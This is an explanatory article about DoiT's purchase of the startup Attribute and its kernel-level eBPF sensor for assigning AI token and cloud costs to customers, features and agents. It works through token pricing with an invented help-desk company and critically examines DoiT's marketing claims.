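# DoiT's purchase of Attribute and its product for tracking AI costs

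## How companies pay for AI and why the bill is hard to divide

Attribute is a software product that divides a company's spending on AI among the customers, product features and automated programs that caused it. DoiT, a firm that helps businesses manage their cloud-computing costs, announced in July 2026 that it had bought the startup Attribute, and launched a product under the same name. The product relies on a sensor, which is software that observes other programs from inside the operating system. For years, companies have divided their cloud bills by simpler means, mostly labels. AI bills are harder to divide, partly because of how providers charge and partly because of how companies connect their programs to the models.

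### Tokens and their prices

Most companies that use a large language model do so through a managed model API, a service such as Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Amazon Bedrock. The company's programs send text to the service, which runs the model, returns an answer and bills by use, usually per token. A token is a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about four characters or three quarters of a word in English, and an average web page is about 2,500 tokens.

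Providers count four kinds of token, including input and output tokens. Input tokens are everything the company sends: the question, the standing instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes back. They cost five times as much as input tokens on Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models.

Cached input is text that the provider recently processed and kept, such as a long set of instructions that opens every request. Reading it again costs between 2.5% and 10% of Anthropic's normal input price, depending on the model. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes, or twice that price for an hour.

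Reasoning tokens are the text that a model generates while it works through a problem, before it answers. Providers bill them as output, but the customer usually cannot read them. On its newer models, Anthropic returns none of this text unless the customer asks for a summary, and it charges for the full reasoning either way, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. An estimate based on the other 162 tokens, which make up the visible answer, would be about a seventh of the actual output charge.

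To price a request, OpenAI applies the model's rate to the tokens in each category and adds the results. Written out:

cost = (*U* × *p*<sub>in</sub> + *C* × *p*<sub>cache</sub> + (*V* + *R*) × *p*<sub>out</sub>) ÷ 1,000,000

*U* is the number of uncached input tokens, *C* the number of cached input tokens, *V* the number of tokens in the visible answer and *R* the number of reasoning tokens. Each *p* is a price in dollars per million tokens. If a request also stores text in the cache, the formula has another term for that text, at the higher storage price.

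Suppose a program answers support emails with Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. The program sends 20,000 tokens, most of them from a product manual that is already in the cache.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
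| New input | 2,000 | $8.00 | $0.0160 |
| Cached input | 18,000 | $0.20 | $0.0036 |
| Visible answer | 500 | $40.00 | $0.0200 |
| Reasoning | 1,500 | $40.00 | $0.0600 |
| Total | 22,000 | | $0.0996 |

The request costs about ten cents, six of them for the reasoning. Without the cache, it would cost 24 cents. The same counts would cost less than three cents with OpenAI's model gpt-6.1-sol, for which OpenAI charges $2, $0.10 and $10. Prices also depend on how the company sends the request. Anthropic charges double for a faster mode of Fable 5.2 and gives a 50% discount on batches of work that can wait. On its recent models, it adds 10% if the customer wants the computing done in the United States.

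To turn a count of tokens into a cost, whoever divides the bill therefore needs to know the model, the kind of token and the terms of each request. They also have to account for differences in how providers record tokens. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic lists them separately. One of Anthropic's sample records has 105 input tokens and another 7,123 read from the cache. A program that treated both providers' records alike would miscount the tokens in one of them.

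Agents make AI bills larger and less regular. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a series of steps by itself, calling tools such as a search engine or a database. At each step, the program normally sends the model the whole history again. An agent that starts from a 10,000-token prompt and adds 1,000 tokens per step will send 390,000 input tokens over twenty steps, though its last request contains only 29,000. Caching removes much of the added cost, but only if the company has set it up and the steps follow one another quickly enough.

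Elastic, which sells monitoring software, estimates in its blog post *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* that agents commonly use five to thirty times as many tokens as a chatbot does on a comparable task. This is a vendor's rough estimate. A finding the post cites from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab is more relevant to dividing a bill. The cost of an identical task varied by up to thirty times from one run to the next, so a company cannot safely multiply the number of tasks by an average cost.

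### The rest of the bill

Some companies also run models themselves, often smaller ones that anyone can download. They rent GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, and typically pay by the hour whether the chips are busy or idle. Some managed models are priced similarly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* page lists an older model, Cohere Command, at $49.50 an hour for reserved capacity with no long commitment. The cost per request then depends on how many requests arrive in that hour, from about five cents each for a thousand to $4.95 each for ten.

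Companies also pay for the ordinary computing around the models, including the servers that run the programs calling them, the databases that hold the documents, and the network traffic between them. Model providers sell some of this as extras. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand web searches. OpenAI rents out small isolated computers, where a model can run code, for $0.03 to $1.92 per twenty-minute session, and Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent runs on its managed service. These charges look trivial beside the token charges, but they add up when an agent makes thousands of calls a night.

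Finally, companies buy subscriptions so that their staff can use an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT at work. A flat fee per user is easy to divide because each subscription is assigned to a named person, although the company can't tell from the fee what that person used the assistant for. The distinction between subscriptions and metered use is also becoming less clear, since OpenAI bills ChatGPT use by the token under some of its agreements with large companies.

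### One company, three customers, two lines

An invented company, Fernhill, shows how these costs get mixed together. It sells help-desk software to a bank, a retailer and a chain of clinics. The software has an AI feature that drafts email replies, another that searches old cases, and an agent that works through refund requests overnight. Each of these three is a workload, meaning one running program or service that someone could assign a cost to.

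All three workloads send their requests to a large language model (LLM) gateway, a program that handles all of Fernhill's model requests so that its engineers can manage passwords and the choice of model in one place. The gateway forwards the requests to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that sells access to models from many developers. Fernhill has one Bedrock account. All three workloads also use a small model that sorts incoming text. Fernhill runs this model itself on one rented GPU cluster.

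A clerk at the bank clicks "draft reply". Because the clerk has logged in, the drafting program has a record of which customer this is. The program passes the email and its instructions to the gateway, which sends them to Bedrock under the gateway's own credentials. Those credentials are the same for everything Fernhill sends, so they don't show whether a request came from the bank or the retailer, or whether it was for a drafted reply or a refund. Fernhill's gateway removes the caller's identity because nobody configured it otherwise. *AI Cost Attribution* (Palmer, 2026), an article on DoiT's site, describes gateways in general as doing this, which is too broad. Elastic recommends using a single gateway because it is a good place to record what each agent run consumed.

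Leaving aside its ordinary servers, Fernhill gets an invoice at the end of the month with one line for the model on Bedrock, $24,000, and one for the GPU cluster, $6,000. Real bills can have just as little detail. Anthropic also sells Claude through its own platform on AWS, where it converts all token charges into one-cent units that appear on the customer's AWS bill as a single line.

AWS offers a cost report that is more detailed than the Bedrock invoice, with separate lines for each type of token, according to AWS's *Understanding your Amazon Bedrock Cost and Usage Report data*. Classmethod's *I tried checking IAM principal-based cost allocation (Amazon Bedrock) from CUR 2.0* reproduces a row for a single hour on 28 July 2026, in which an account used eleven output tokens of Claude Sonnet 5 for $0.00011. Since April 2026 companies can also break down Bedrock costs by the user or role that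 made the call, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced. Fernhill gains little from either, because every call comes from the gateway's role, so Fernhill still can't see whether the bank or the retailer used the tokens.

Suppose each customer pays Fernhill $15,000 a month. With no better method, the finance department divides the $30,000 bill equally among the three customers and concludes that Fernhill earns $5,000 on each. The table compares that guess with what each customer actually used.

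| Customer | Pays | Cost, split equally | Cost by actual use | Left over, by actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $15,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Retailer | $15,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 | −$2,000 |
| Clinics | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,500 | $9,500 |

Fernhill loses money on the retailer without knowing it. If it signs up three more retailers at the same price, it will lose more. It may also lose the clinics to a cheaper competitor, even though it could afford to give them a discount. The retailer's $17,000 may be due to a simple fault, such as the refund agent hitting an error every night and repeating the same failed step until morning. Fernhill couldn't tell from the invoice whether the charges came from a fault like this or from a busy month.

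*Why We're Launching Attribute™* (Solovey, 2026) explains DoiT's interest in cost per customer with three questions: what it costs to serve each customer, which AI features are cutting into profit margins, and which agents spend money without producing anything useful. The article is a sales pitch, but these are ordinary questions for any business whose costs rise with use. Traditional software companies could often ignore them because one more click cost almost nothing, but Fernhill can't because it pays ten cents for each request.

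"Actual use" in the table depends on some choices. When the bank sends the morning's first request, that request incurs the charge for storing the product manual in the cache, and the retailer's next request reads the manual at a fraction of the price. Someone has to decide whether the bank should bear the whole storage charge. The GPU cluster raises the same problem on a larger scale, because Fernhill also pays for the hours when no customer used it.

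### Tags, attribution and FinOps

Companies faced a version of this problem well before they bought AI. A large cloud bill covers thousands of servers, disks and databases, and the finance department wants to know whose they are. The standard solution is to label each resource with a tag and group costs by tag. If every server that belongs to the search team is tagged "search", the company can quickly find the team's total. For AI agents, AWS's *Agent cost visibility and attribution* suggests tags for the agent, its role, the workflow, the type of task and the environment, such as testing or live use.

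A tag works well on something that has one owner. Fernhill's GPU cluster serves three customers and three workloads at once, so a tag can show that the cluster belongs to Fernhill's AI team but not how to divide its cost. Tags also depend on people remembering to apply them. AWS lists uneven tagging among the common faults, where a company defines a set of tags but staff apply them inconsistently, and the cost reports go wrong without anyone noticing. AWS also has a five-level scale of how well a company tracks its agents' costs. At the lowest level, the company can see costs only for the account as a whole and learns of surprises afterwards.

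Cost attribution means assigning each part of a bill to the customer, team, feature or agent that caused it. It is part of FinOps, the practice of tracking and managing what a company spends on cloud computing and, increasingly, on AI. Larger companies have small FinOps teams, and a trade body, the FinOps Foundation, surveys them every year.

Managing AI costs has quickly become part of the job for people who oversee technology spending. In the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026*, 98% of respondents managed AI spending, up from 63% in 2025 and 31% in 2024. The 1,192 respondents belong to the FinOps community, and 47% of responses came from organizations with at least 10,000 employees, so the survey does not represent companies in general. One chart also labels the 98% as covering what teams manage now and in the next twelve months, so some respondents were probably still only planning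 to manage AI spending. Even with these limits, the rise since 2024 is large.

The same respondents said AI costs were harder to allocate to business units than traditional infrastructure costs. When the Foundation asked which tool features they wanted that did not yet exist, detailed monitoring of tokens, model requests and GPU use came first.

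## The purchase and the product launch

DoiT's chief executive, Vadim Solovey, announced a product for this kind of monitoring in a blog post on July 1, 2026. He wrote that DoiT had built it because labels and added code can't keep up with AI systems, and he did not mention buying another company. DoiT's press release of July 7, *DoiT Launches Attribute™* (Heinemann, 2026), also presents Attribute simply as a DoiT technology, already on general sale.

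CRN, a trade magazine for firms that sell and support other companies' technology, reported the purchase the same day. *DoiT Buys AI FinOps Startup Attribute, Launches AI Token Cost Management Product* says that DoiT "has acquired" the startup and based the new product on its technology, but the article's short description says "is buying". Neither wording gives a closing date, nor do the two companies' announcements. Attribute confirmed the deal in an undated statement to its customers, which refers to Solovey's post as the acquisition announcement.

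On July 10, CRN published *Cloud Star DoiT On Buying Startups, AI 'Tokenomics' Shift And AWS BVR* (Haranas, 2026), an interview with Amit Kinha, DoiT's field chief technology officer. Kinha said other vendors had responded to AI spending by connecting more data sources and building bigger dashboards, which DoiT thought would help but not solve the problem. He said DoiT found that Attribute already had the technology it wanted and "moved quickly to acquire it".

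The companies did not disclose the price. On August 17, the Israeli business site CTech put it at an "estimated $65 million" in the headline of a story by Meir Orbach. It isn't clear who made the estimate.

Attribute's earlier funding is also uncertain. One page of Startupim, a directory of Israeli startups, lists a single $13.5 million round in March 2025. Another lists a round that month, led by the venture firm S Capital, for an undisclosed amount. If the $13.5 million figure and the $65 million purchase price are both about right, DoiT paid nearly five times what Attribute had raised.

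### What Attribute sold before the deal

Izhak Zimmermann and Liad Tropp founded Attribute in 2023, with offices in San Francisco and Israel. It was still small when DoiT bought it, with 39 employees in September 2026 according to Startupim. Zimmermann is now the product's general manager at DoiT.

The startup began by tracking cloud costs in general. In *Attribute*, a FinOps Foundation directory entry from around the end of 2025, the company described a sensor that groups cloud costs by business measures without tags. The entry doesn't mention AI. In April 2026 the software review site G2 carried a similar description, in which Attribute called itself "the first Runtime FinOps platform". "Runtime" means the software observes what programs use while they run, whereas most cost tools analyze the bill afterwards.

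By July, AI had moved to the top of Attribute's website, *AI & Cloud Cost Observability without tagging*. Attribute still offered to divide the cost of databases, storage and network traffic, and it covered services such as Snowflake, which stores and analyzes business data. A sample dashboard shows a feature called "auto-summary" using 12.4 million tokens of Claude Sonnet for $19,400. That is about $1,560 per million tokens, nearly forty times the output price of Claude Fable 5.2. The figure is hard to believe even if it includes servers and databases, and the dashboard is probably a mock-up.

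The site also displayed the logos of nine customers, among them the work-management company monday, the property site PropertyGuru, the insurer Hippo, the browser maker Island and the security firms Claroty and Salt. Two engineers gave testimonials. Ziv Sivan of Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, was glad to stop tagging thousands of resources. Omri Cohen of Island said Attribute showed what each customer costs and why. Both testimonials describe the older cloud product as much as the new one. The only testimonial about AI came from an unnamed pricing executive at a software company, who said the company could now price AI features based on real margins.

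Attribute told its existing customers that the product would develop faster under DoiT and cover more providers. It said nothing about their prices or contracts.

### How DoiT makes its money

DoiT is much older and larger than Attribute. Solovey wrote that it had spent fifteen years helping customers with shared cloud costs. DoiT took no outside investment until 2019, when Charlesbank, a private equity firm, and affiliated investors put in more than $100 million, partly to pay for acquisitions. Two years later it bought ProdOps, an Israeli cloud services company. In *DoiT International acquires Israel-based ProdOps.io to combine cloud services*, Spiro (2021) described DoiT as a "multi-cloud software and managed service provider", meaning it sold software and looked after customers' systems for them.

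DoiT's main product today is Cloud Intelligence, a package of cost-tracking software, consulting and technical support. The paid tiers include help from the company's engineers, according to the FinOps Foundation's *DoiT* entry.

DoiT also resells cloud services. A reseller bills customers for computing that AWS or another provider supplies, and usually earns a margin on what they spend. Haranas credits DoiT with billions of dollars in AWS sales. In 2023, DoiT and AWS signed a five-year agreement to generate $5 billion in business. DoiT also offers AWS products to other resellers through an alliance with the technology distributor Ingram Micro.

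These interests can conflict with the aim of cutting a customer's bill. Suppose Fernhill bought its Bedrock service through a reseller that kept a hypothetical 3%, or $720 of the $24,000 monthly bill. If a cost tool exposed the fault in the refund agent and saved Fernhill $8,000 a month, the reseller would lose $240 a month. But it would lose the whole $720 if Fernhill left for a competitor with a better tool, so it still has a good reason to find the fault.

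The conflict is greater when the advice is about where to run something. An AWS reseller would lose its entire margin if Fernhill moved from Bedrock to a provider it didn't resell. DoiT also helps create the spending that Attribute measures. Kinha told CRN that DoiT usually takes a customer from a business case to a working system on AWS in four to eight weeks. Customers who buy cloud services through DoiT therefore have some reason to get a second opinion when it recommends AWS over a cheaper alternative.

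The amount of spending that DoiT oversees is less certain. In the July press release, Heinemann wrote that DoiT "manages" more than $20 billion for 4,500 customers in 27 countries. A week earlier, Solovey wrote that it "has managed" that much, which could be a total over many years. If the figure is annual, the average customer spends about $4.4 million a year on cloud services. Other DoiT pages have given $8 billion, and it isn't clear how the two figures relate. The $20 billion seems more likely to be a running total, given the AWS target of $1 billion a year, although DoiT's software can also track spending that DoiT doesn't sell.

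### Five purchases in eighteen months

Attribute was the fifth company DoiT had bought since early 2025, by CRN's count. PrivSource's *DoiT Acquires CloudWize* (2025) dates the purchase of the first, PerfectScale, to February 4, 2025. PerfectScale works on Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across a group of servers.

| Company | Date of purchase | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| PerfectScale | February 2025 | Reduces waste in Kubernetes systems |
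| LiveDiagrams | By October 2025 | Draws maps of a company's cloud systems |
| CloudWize | October 2025 | Finds insecure settings and breaches of compliance rules |
| SELECT | January 2026 | Improves the cost and speed of Snowflake |
| Attribute | July 2026 | Assigns AI and shared cloud costs to whoever caused them |

DoiT described the CloudWize deal as part of a $250 million investment in AI-driven tools for managing cloud systems and their costs. Solovey said DoiT bought CloudWize, a security company, because many cost problems start with misconfigured systems. If DoiT paid for Attribute from the same budget, the estimated price would be about a quarter of the total.

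Attribute overlaps with two of the earlier purchases because it also covers Kubernetes and Snowflake, but its purpose is different. PerfectScale can show Fernhill that a group of servers is larger than necessary, while Attribute is supposed to show how much of that group the retailer used. Kinha called the purchase "a deliberate, strategic shift" for DoiT.

### What DoiT promised

DoiT set out the product's abilities in the press release and on two sales pages, DoiT's *Put your AI spend under a microscope* from July and DoiT's *Trace Every AI Token to the Customer, Feature, and Agent Behind It* from August. It promised that Attribute would:

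- install in about 15 minutes and report costs per customer, feature and agent the same day, without tags, code changes or an SDK (here, a code library that engineers add to a program so that it reports its model calls);
- trace all use of GPUs, processors, memory and networks to the program and request responsible;
- detect each call to a managed model API and match it with the provider's cost data, so that spending on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Gemini and Amazon Bedrock goes to the right workload, customer and agent, even through an LLM gateway;
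- separate input, output, cached and reasoning tokens;
- distinguish use by people from use by agents and other automated programs;
- divide the cost of shared Kubernetes systems, databases, storage and networks in the same way, and so show the profit margin on each customer;
- flag unexpected jumps in use, and pause access keys or switch models when use breaks a company's policy.

For Fernhill, the cost of the bank clerk's drafted reply would appear under the bank and the drafting feature, even though the gateway had sent the request under its own credentials. Heinemann wrote that the results would hold up in an audit. Kinha told CRN that no other vendor could do this.

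Some details don't quite match. The press release lists reasoning tokens, but both sales pages list only input, output and cached tokens. The shorter list may be shorthand, since providers bill reasoning tokens as output. Attribute's own site offered a 15-minute installation in one place and a 30-minute one in another, with costs per customer "by next week" instead of the same day.

A larger discrepancy concerns how much work Attribute requires. According to the press release, the figures take "no engineering effort to produce or maintain", but on the August page DoiT offers engineers to customize Attribute for each customer and connect it to their workflows. Both statements could be true if the customer's own staff do none of the work, or if the basic reports work immediately and only the more specific ones need setting up. A company that wants costs for each of its product features should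 ask which applies.

DoiT also promises to pause keys, but it advertises "read-only access" on the same page, and software that can only read a system can't switch off a key in it. Some other component with permission to make changes would have to do that.

Solovey and Kinha both placed the product in a field they call tokenomics, the study of what AI tokens cost and what they are worth to a business. (The word has an unrelated meaning in cryptocurrency.) The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, and the FinOps Foundation had announced plans to form a Tokenomics Foundation to set standards. Kinha said that DoiT intends to be "the company most closely identified with it".

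In Solovey's example of what tokenomics should reveal, a customer's session uses 47,000 tokens. Of these, 31,000 go to a feature that accounts for 80% of the likelihood that customers renew, and 16,000 go to an experimental feature. A sensor might supply the token counts, but the link to renewals would have to come from the company's sales records, and the list of promises doesn't cover that.

### After the launch

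By August, DoiT's product page listed eight customers. Five of them, Hippo, Island, Claroty, Salt and PropertyGuru, had already appeared on Attribute's site. Flooid, Finlex and Accrete AI were new, and four companies from Attribute's site, monday, Cynet, BigPanda and Shasta Cloud, were missing. The lists don't show whether the missing companies stopped being customers or how much the added ones use the product.

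On its August page, DoiT gave no price and invited buyers to get in touch. It also offered Attribute through the AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure marketplaces. Large AWS customers often commit to spending a certain amount in return for a discount, and DoiT told them they could align their payments for Attribute with such an agreement. This could make the product almost free for a company that would otherwise fall short of its commitment, though it is an ordinary extra cost for one that already spends enough.

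DoiT's business with AWS partners continued to grow. In September, DoiT (2026) announced that its PartnerOps software would help other service providers meet a new AWS requirement to prove that they have delivered AI projects.

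## DoiT's case for measuring inside the operating system

All the figures DoiT promises depend on measuring programs from inside the operating system as they run. DoiT argues that no other method can divide an AI bill completely. It makes a good case against the other methods, but a weaker case that its own method can divide the whole bill.

### What labels and added code miss

Solovey accepts that the older methods work tolerably for traditional cloud computing, where shared systems change slowly and most resources have a clear owner. Often neither is true of AI systems. Fernhill's GPU cluster and Bedrock account, for instance, have no single owner to put on a tag. Giving each customer a separate access key would help divide the Bedrock bill, but not the cluster's costs, because, as Heinemann pointed out, a single GPU can run many models at once.

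Solovey, in *Introducing Attribute™*, cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that companies track only 43% of cloud costs by unit, such as by customer. He concludes that tags can't track most of a modern cloud bill. The estimate doesn't show that, since many companies may not have tried to track their costs by unit.

Companies can get around the limits of tags with instrumentation, meaning code or settings that make a program report what it does. Fernhill's engineers could wrap every model call in an SDK that records the customer and the feature. Those records would be excellent, but DoiT objects that an SDK records only the calls that someone remembered to wrap. An unwrapped test script from last year may still be running, and Fernhill can't edit a program it bought from another vendor. If the wrapped calls account for $19,000 of the $24,000 Bedrock bill, the finance department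 still has to guess who spent the other $5,000.

Other monitoring companies describe the same problem. According to Splunk's tutorial *Phase 3*, many organizations have applications they cannot or will not instrument, such as old systems and vendors' programs. In *eBPF AI monitoring*, New Relic recommends its own sensor for finding programs that call a model without a company's knowledge. Both companies promote sensors like Attribute's, so they have an interest in making this point, but old and purchased software is a familiar obstacle.

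DoiT also argues that engineers can't keep up with agents. In Solovey's example, an agent starts a thousand sub-agents overnight, and the bill arrives before anyone has labeled the new calls. This is a strong argument against tags and written rules for dividing costs, because an agent chooses its steps as it works and nobody can list them beforehand. It is a weaker argument against an SDK, which will record every call if all the sub-agents call the model through one function and Fernhill has wrapped that function.

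DoiT instead measures in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs normally have to go through to use the network, memory or a device. Even without an SDK, Fernhill's forgotten test script has to go through the kernel to reach Bedrock. This is the best part of DoiT's argument, because coverage no longer depends on engineers remembering to add the SDK.

Solovey goes further and calls measurement in the kernel "the only architecture that produces complete attribution". The kernel handles every request the drafting program sends, but that doesn't guarantee complete attribution, because the kernel has no list of Fernhill's customers. The sensor can find the bank's name only if Fernhill's software has put it somewhere in the traffic. Solovey criticizes rival tools for reconstructing attribution from metadata (information about a request, such as its sender), but Attribute also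 needs metadata to identify customers.

Yaron (2024) made the same case against tags before the AI product existed. *Unlocking Cloud Cost Visibility with eBPF* covers general cloud costs and does not mention tokens or models.

### How eBPF works

eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel itself. The letters stand for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", a name left over from its first use, which was filtering network traffic.

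An eBPF program is attached to a point in the kernel, called a hook, and runs whenever the kernel reaches it. Netdata, which makes monitoring software, mentions two kinds of hook. Kernel developers place tracepoints in the code in advance, while engineers can add a kprobe to almost any kernel function. When Fernhill's drafting program opens a network connection, the kernel reaches a hook, runs the eBPF program there and continues. The eBPF program might copy the process number, the time and the destination. The sensor consists of the eBPF program and software outside the kernel that collects these records.

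eBPF programs can also attach to functions in ordinary software libraries. Attribute evidently uses this to read encrypted traffic. DoiT's *Attribute Java Instrumentation Guide* explains that the sensor needs a shared encryption library to observe, and that Java programs, which do their own encryption, require an extra component.

Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks it. Palmer (2026) explains in *What is an eBPF sensor?* that the verifier makes sure the program will always finish, will not read memory outside its bounds and cannot crash the kernel. The verifier works through the possible paths in the code and rejects the program if it can't establish that they are safe.

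Kernel modules, an older way to add code to the kernel, don't go through such a check. A module has full access to the kernel's memory, so one bug can crash the machine. Engineers also have to rebuild and test it for each kernel version. Monitoring code that runs inside an application avoids this danger but can report only what that application exposes. Vendors often call such code an "agent", which is unrelated to AI agents. Palmer presents eBPF as combining a module's wide view with much less risk.

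That is broadly right, but an eBPF program can use only the hooks and functions that the kernel makes available, so it can't observe quite everything a module can. Researchers have also found security flaws in the verifier. And the verifier checks only the code that runs in the kernel, not the rest of the sensor, which usually has extensive permissions. On Amazon's container service, DoiT's sensor runs in a privileged mode with access to every process on the host, according to the company's *Attribute Sensor for AWS ECS*. The open-source sensor in Splunk's tutorial needs similar permissions. So although a crash is unlikely, Fernhill would have to trust DoiT with broad access to its servers.

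Fernhill would install one sensor on each host to cover all the programs on that machine. For a standalone server, DoiT's *Attribute EC2 Sensor Installation* specifies Linux kernel 5.10 or newer and sets a memory limit of 500 MiB. DoiT promises no loss of performance in its *Overview*. It is more careful in *Before you begin*, a long file of the company's technical documentation, which says the sensor's processor use stayed within a 5% cap in tests at peak load. That would be a small but nonzero load for most companies.

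### Following the bank's request

The example of the bank clerk's drafted reply shows how the measurements are supposed to be converted into a cost. DoiT and Attribute describe most of the steps, but they often state what a step produces without explaining how. The table marks the methods that are inferred from how similar sensors work.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The drafting program calls the model through the gateway, and the sensor records the process, container and pod | DoiT describes it |
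| The sensor recognizes the provider and model | Attribute gives the result; method inferred |
| The sensor reads the token counts | Attribute gives the result for Claude; method inferred |
| The sensor finds the bank's identifier in the clerk's incoming request | Attribute describes it in outline |
| The software connects the clerk's request with the model call | DoiT gives the result; method inferred |
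| DoiT's servers combine the records with billing data | DoiT describes it in outline |
| The cost appears under the bank and the drafting feature | DoiT describes it, using categories the customer defines |

Kubernetes runs containers, which are packaged programs, in groups called pods. The sensor can use the names that pods already have in Kubernetes. On a standalone server, the person who installs the sensor types in the workload's name. That name is a label, but Fernhill would need only one for each server or for each image it copies to new servers.

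According to Palmer, the sensor reads the drafting program's request as it leaves the machine running the program, before the gateway mixes it with other requests. Fernhill would therefore need a sensor on that machine. A sensor only on the gateway's machine could still read incoming requests, but it would have to infer the caller from the network address or the content.

New Relic's sensor identifies model providers from the web requests that programs send them, then reports the model, the token use and any errors. Attribute's sensor probably works the same way. A request normally names the model, and the provider's reply includes the token counts. With a gateway, the drafting program sends its request to the gateway's address instead of Bedrock's, so the sensor would have to recognize the request by its format. Attribute describes its gateway support as "OpenAI-native", which may mean that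 it works with gateways that use OpenAI's format. The software also has to avoid counting the request twice, once as it enters the gateway and again as it leaves. DoiT doesn't explain how it does this.

The evidence that the sensor reads token counts is thin. Attribute says on its page about Claude that the sensor extracts them, but the sample code DoiT publishes builds a record with only the host, request type, address, number of requests and total time. Other records may well contain token counts. Fernhill could check, because DoiT sends the data in an open format, OpenTelemetry, and lets customers route it through their own collection point.

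### Finding the customer

The model call shows which program ran up the cost, but not which customer it was working for. Attribute finds the customer by deep packet inspection, which means reading the contents of network traffic as well as its source and destination. According to Attribute's *Know the True Cost of Every Customer*, the sensor looks for client IDs, HTTP headers and JSON Web Tokens. HTTP headers are lines sent before the content of a web request. A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a signed piece of text that is often sent with a request to prove who is logged in. It is unrelated to the tokens that models read. When the clerk clicks "draft reply", the request to Fernhill might include a JWT containing the bank's account number.

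DoiT's documentation seems to conflict with this. DoiT states that the sensor ignores cookies and does not parse or transmit authentication tokens, but a JWT is usually an authentication token. The sensor may read only the account number and discard the rest, but DoiT doesn't document this. Fernhill's security team should ask DoiT, since someone who copies a valid JWT can often act as the user it belongs to.

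Attribute also promises to find identifiers automatically, with no change to code or configuration. That may be possible where a company uses a common format. Traceable, a security company whose product also has to find identifiers, has customers configure how it does so. Traceable's *User Attribution* describes separate settings for different login methods. Traceable supplies default rules for the places where identifiers usually appear, and customers can change them. DoiT's product also appears to need some setup. Its report on how customers share a cluster works only for companies that have configured identifiers in the sensor, and so far only with AWS data.

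The software then has to connect the clerk's request with the model call that followed. If the drafting program handles one request at a time, the process number and the timing are enough. But programs often handle dozens at once, so the sensor needs more specific information, such as which thread (a separate line of work within a process) received the request and sent the model call. The sensor in Splunk's tutorial solves this by adding a marker to the traffic. Attribute's sensor presumably doesn't, because DoiT describes it as read-only.

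Research suggests that a sensor can make such connections. Poeng and Schumacher, computer scientists at the University of Namur, proposed a system that uses eBPF to link network traffic within a host, so as to trace attackers who move from one system to another. But they designed it for security, and billing customers may require more accuracy than raising an alarm. Making these connections is the least documented step in DoiT's account, and an error there would mean charging the wrong customer.

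The costs of Fernhill's refund agent are harder to trace because it works through a list overnight, so no request from the retailer arrives just before each model call. The sensor would have to find the retailer's number elsewhere, perhaps in a database query or in the text sent to the model. DoiT's reports label requests without an identifier "anonymous". The refund agent's costs could end up in that category, although they are the costs Fernhill most needs to explain.

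### From usage to cost

According to DoiT, the sensor adds up its measurements inside the customer's systems, removes sensitive data and sends the totals to DoiT. DoiT gets the prices separately, from the cloud providers' billing reports and through keys that can read usage and cost data from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Providers don't normally list each request on the bill, so the software has to match its records with hourly or daily totals. Suppose Bedrock charges Fernhill $400 for ten million output tokens on one day. The sensor has recorded 2.5 million for the bank, 5 million for the retailer and 1.5 million for the clinics. At the same price per token, their shares are $100, $200 and $60. The remaining $40 can't be assigned to a customer, perhaps because a program ran on a machine without a sensor. DoiT says it shows such spending openly, which is valuable because spreading the $40 over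 the three customers would hide the gap.

DoiT promises cost figures on the day of installation, but AWS can take up to 48 hours to update its billing data. DoiT therefore tells customers that the latest stable daily figures are two days old. The sensor could show a jump in token use sooner, with an estimated price.

The software also needs a rule for what counts as a feature. In Attribute's sample dashboard, each feature is a web address within the product, such as one for checkout. This would work for Fernhill if drafting replies had its own address. DoiT doesn't document how it identifies an agent. An agent that runs in its own container would be easy to recognize. But many sub-agents are a series of model calls within one process, and the kernel would show Solovey's thousand sub-agents as a single program. The sensor would again need an identifier in the traffic to separate them.

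DoiT's *Attribute Service Description* says that the customer defines the teams, features and other categories. Over the first 90 days, DoiT's engineers are to install the sensor, design the categories, compare the results with the cloud bills and adjust them. The customer must maintain the sensor and help keep the categories up to date. Basic figures might still arrive on the first day, but DoiT was wrong to promise in its press release that the customer's engineers would have nothing to do to get costs per feature.

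### Which providers the documentation covers

At the launch, DoiT named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. Its documentation describes a report that gives the cost of each type of token for all four, as well as for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The report covers Gemini through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for AI models. The sample entry shows nine cents' worth of output tokens from an OpenAI model, but it doesn't include a customer or workload.

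DoiT documents only one AI report that divides costs by customer and workload, and that report is for OpenAI. It returns results only if the company has connected OpenAI and set up a customer identifier. DoiT's *Overview* likewise lists token costs only for OpenAI.

The documentation may be out of date. Attribute says OpenAI was the first AI service it supported, so its support for the others is newer. It also promises costs per workload and per customer for Claude. The dashboard may also show more than customers can download in a report. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since New Relic's sensor covers the same four providers. But Fernhill uses Bedrock, so it should ask DoiT to divide a real Bedrock bill among several customers before buying.

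New Relic's product already reports token use for each service without added code, which also weakens Kinha's statement that no other vendor could do what Attribute does. If Attribute can do something unique, it is more likely to be identifying the customer and linking the tokens to the bill.

### People and automated programs

DoiT also promises to separate human use from automated use, which mostly means telling whether a person or a script is calling the company's product. The retailer's staff might click "draft reply" a few hundred times a day, while a script the retailer wrote requests thousands of drafts through the same account. If Fernhill charges per employee, serving the script could cost Fernhill more than the retailer pays.

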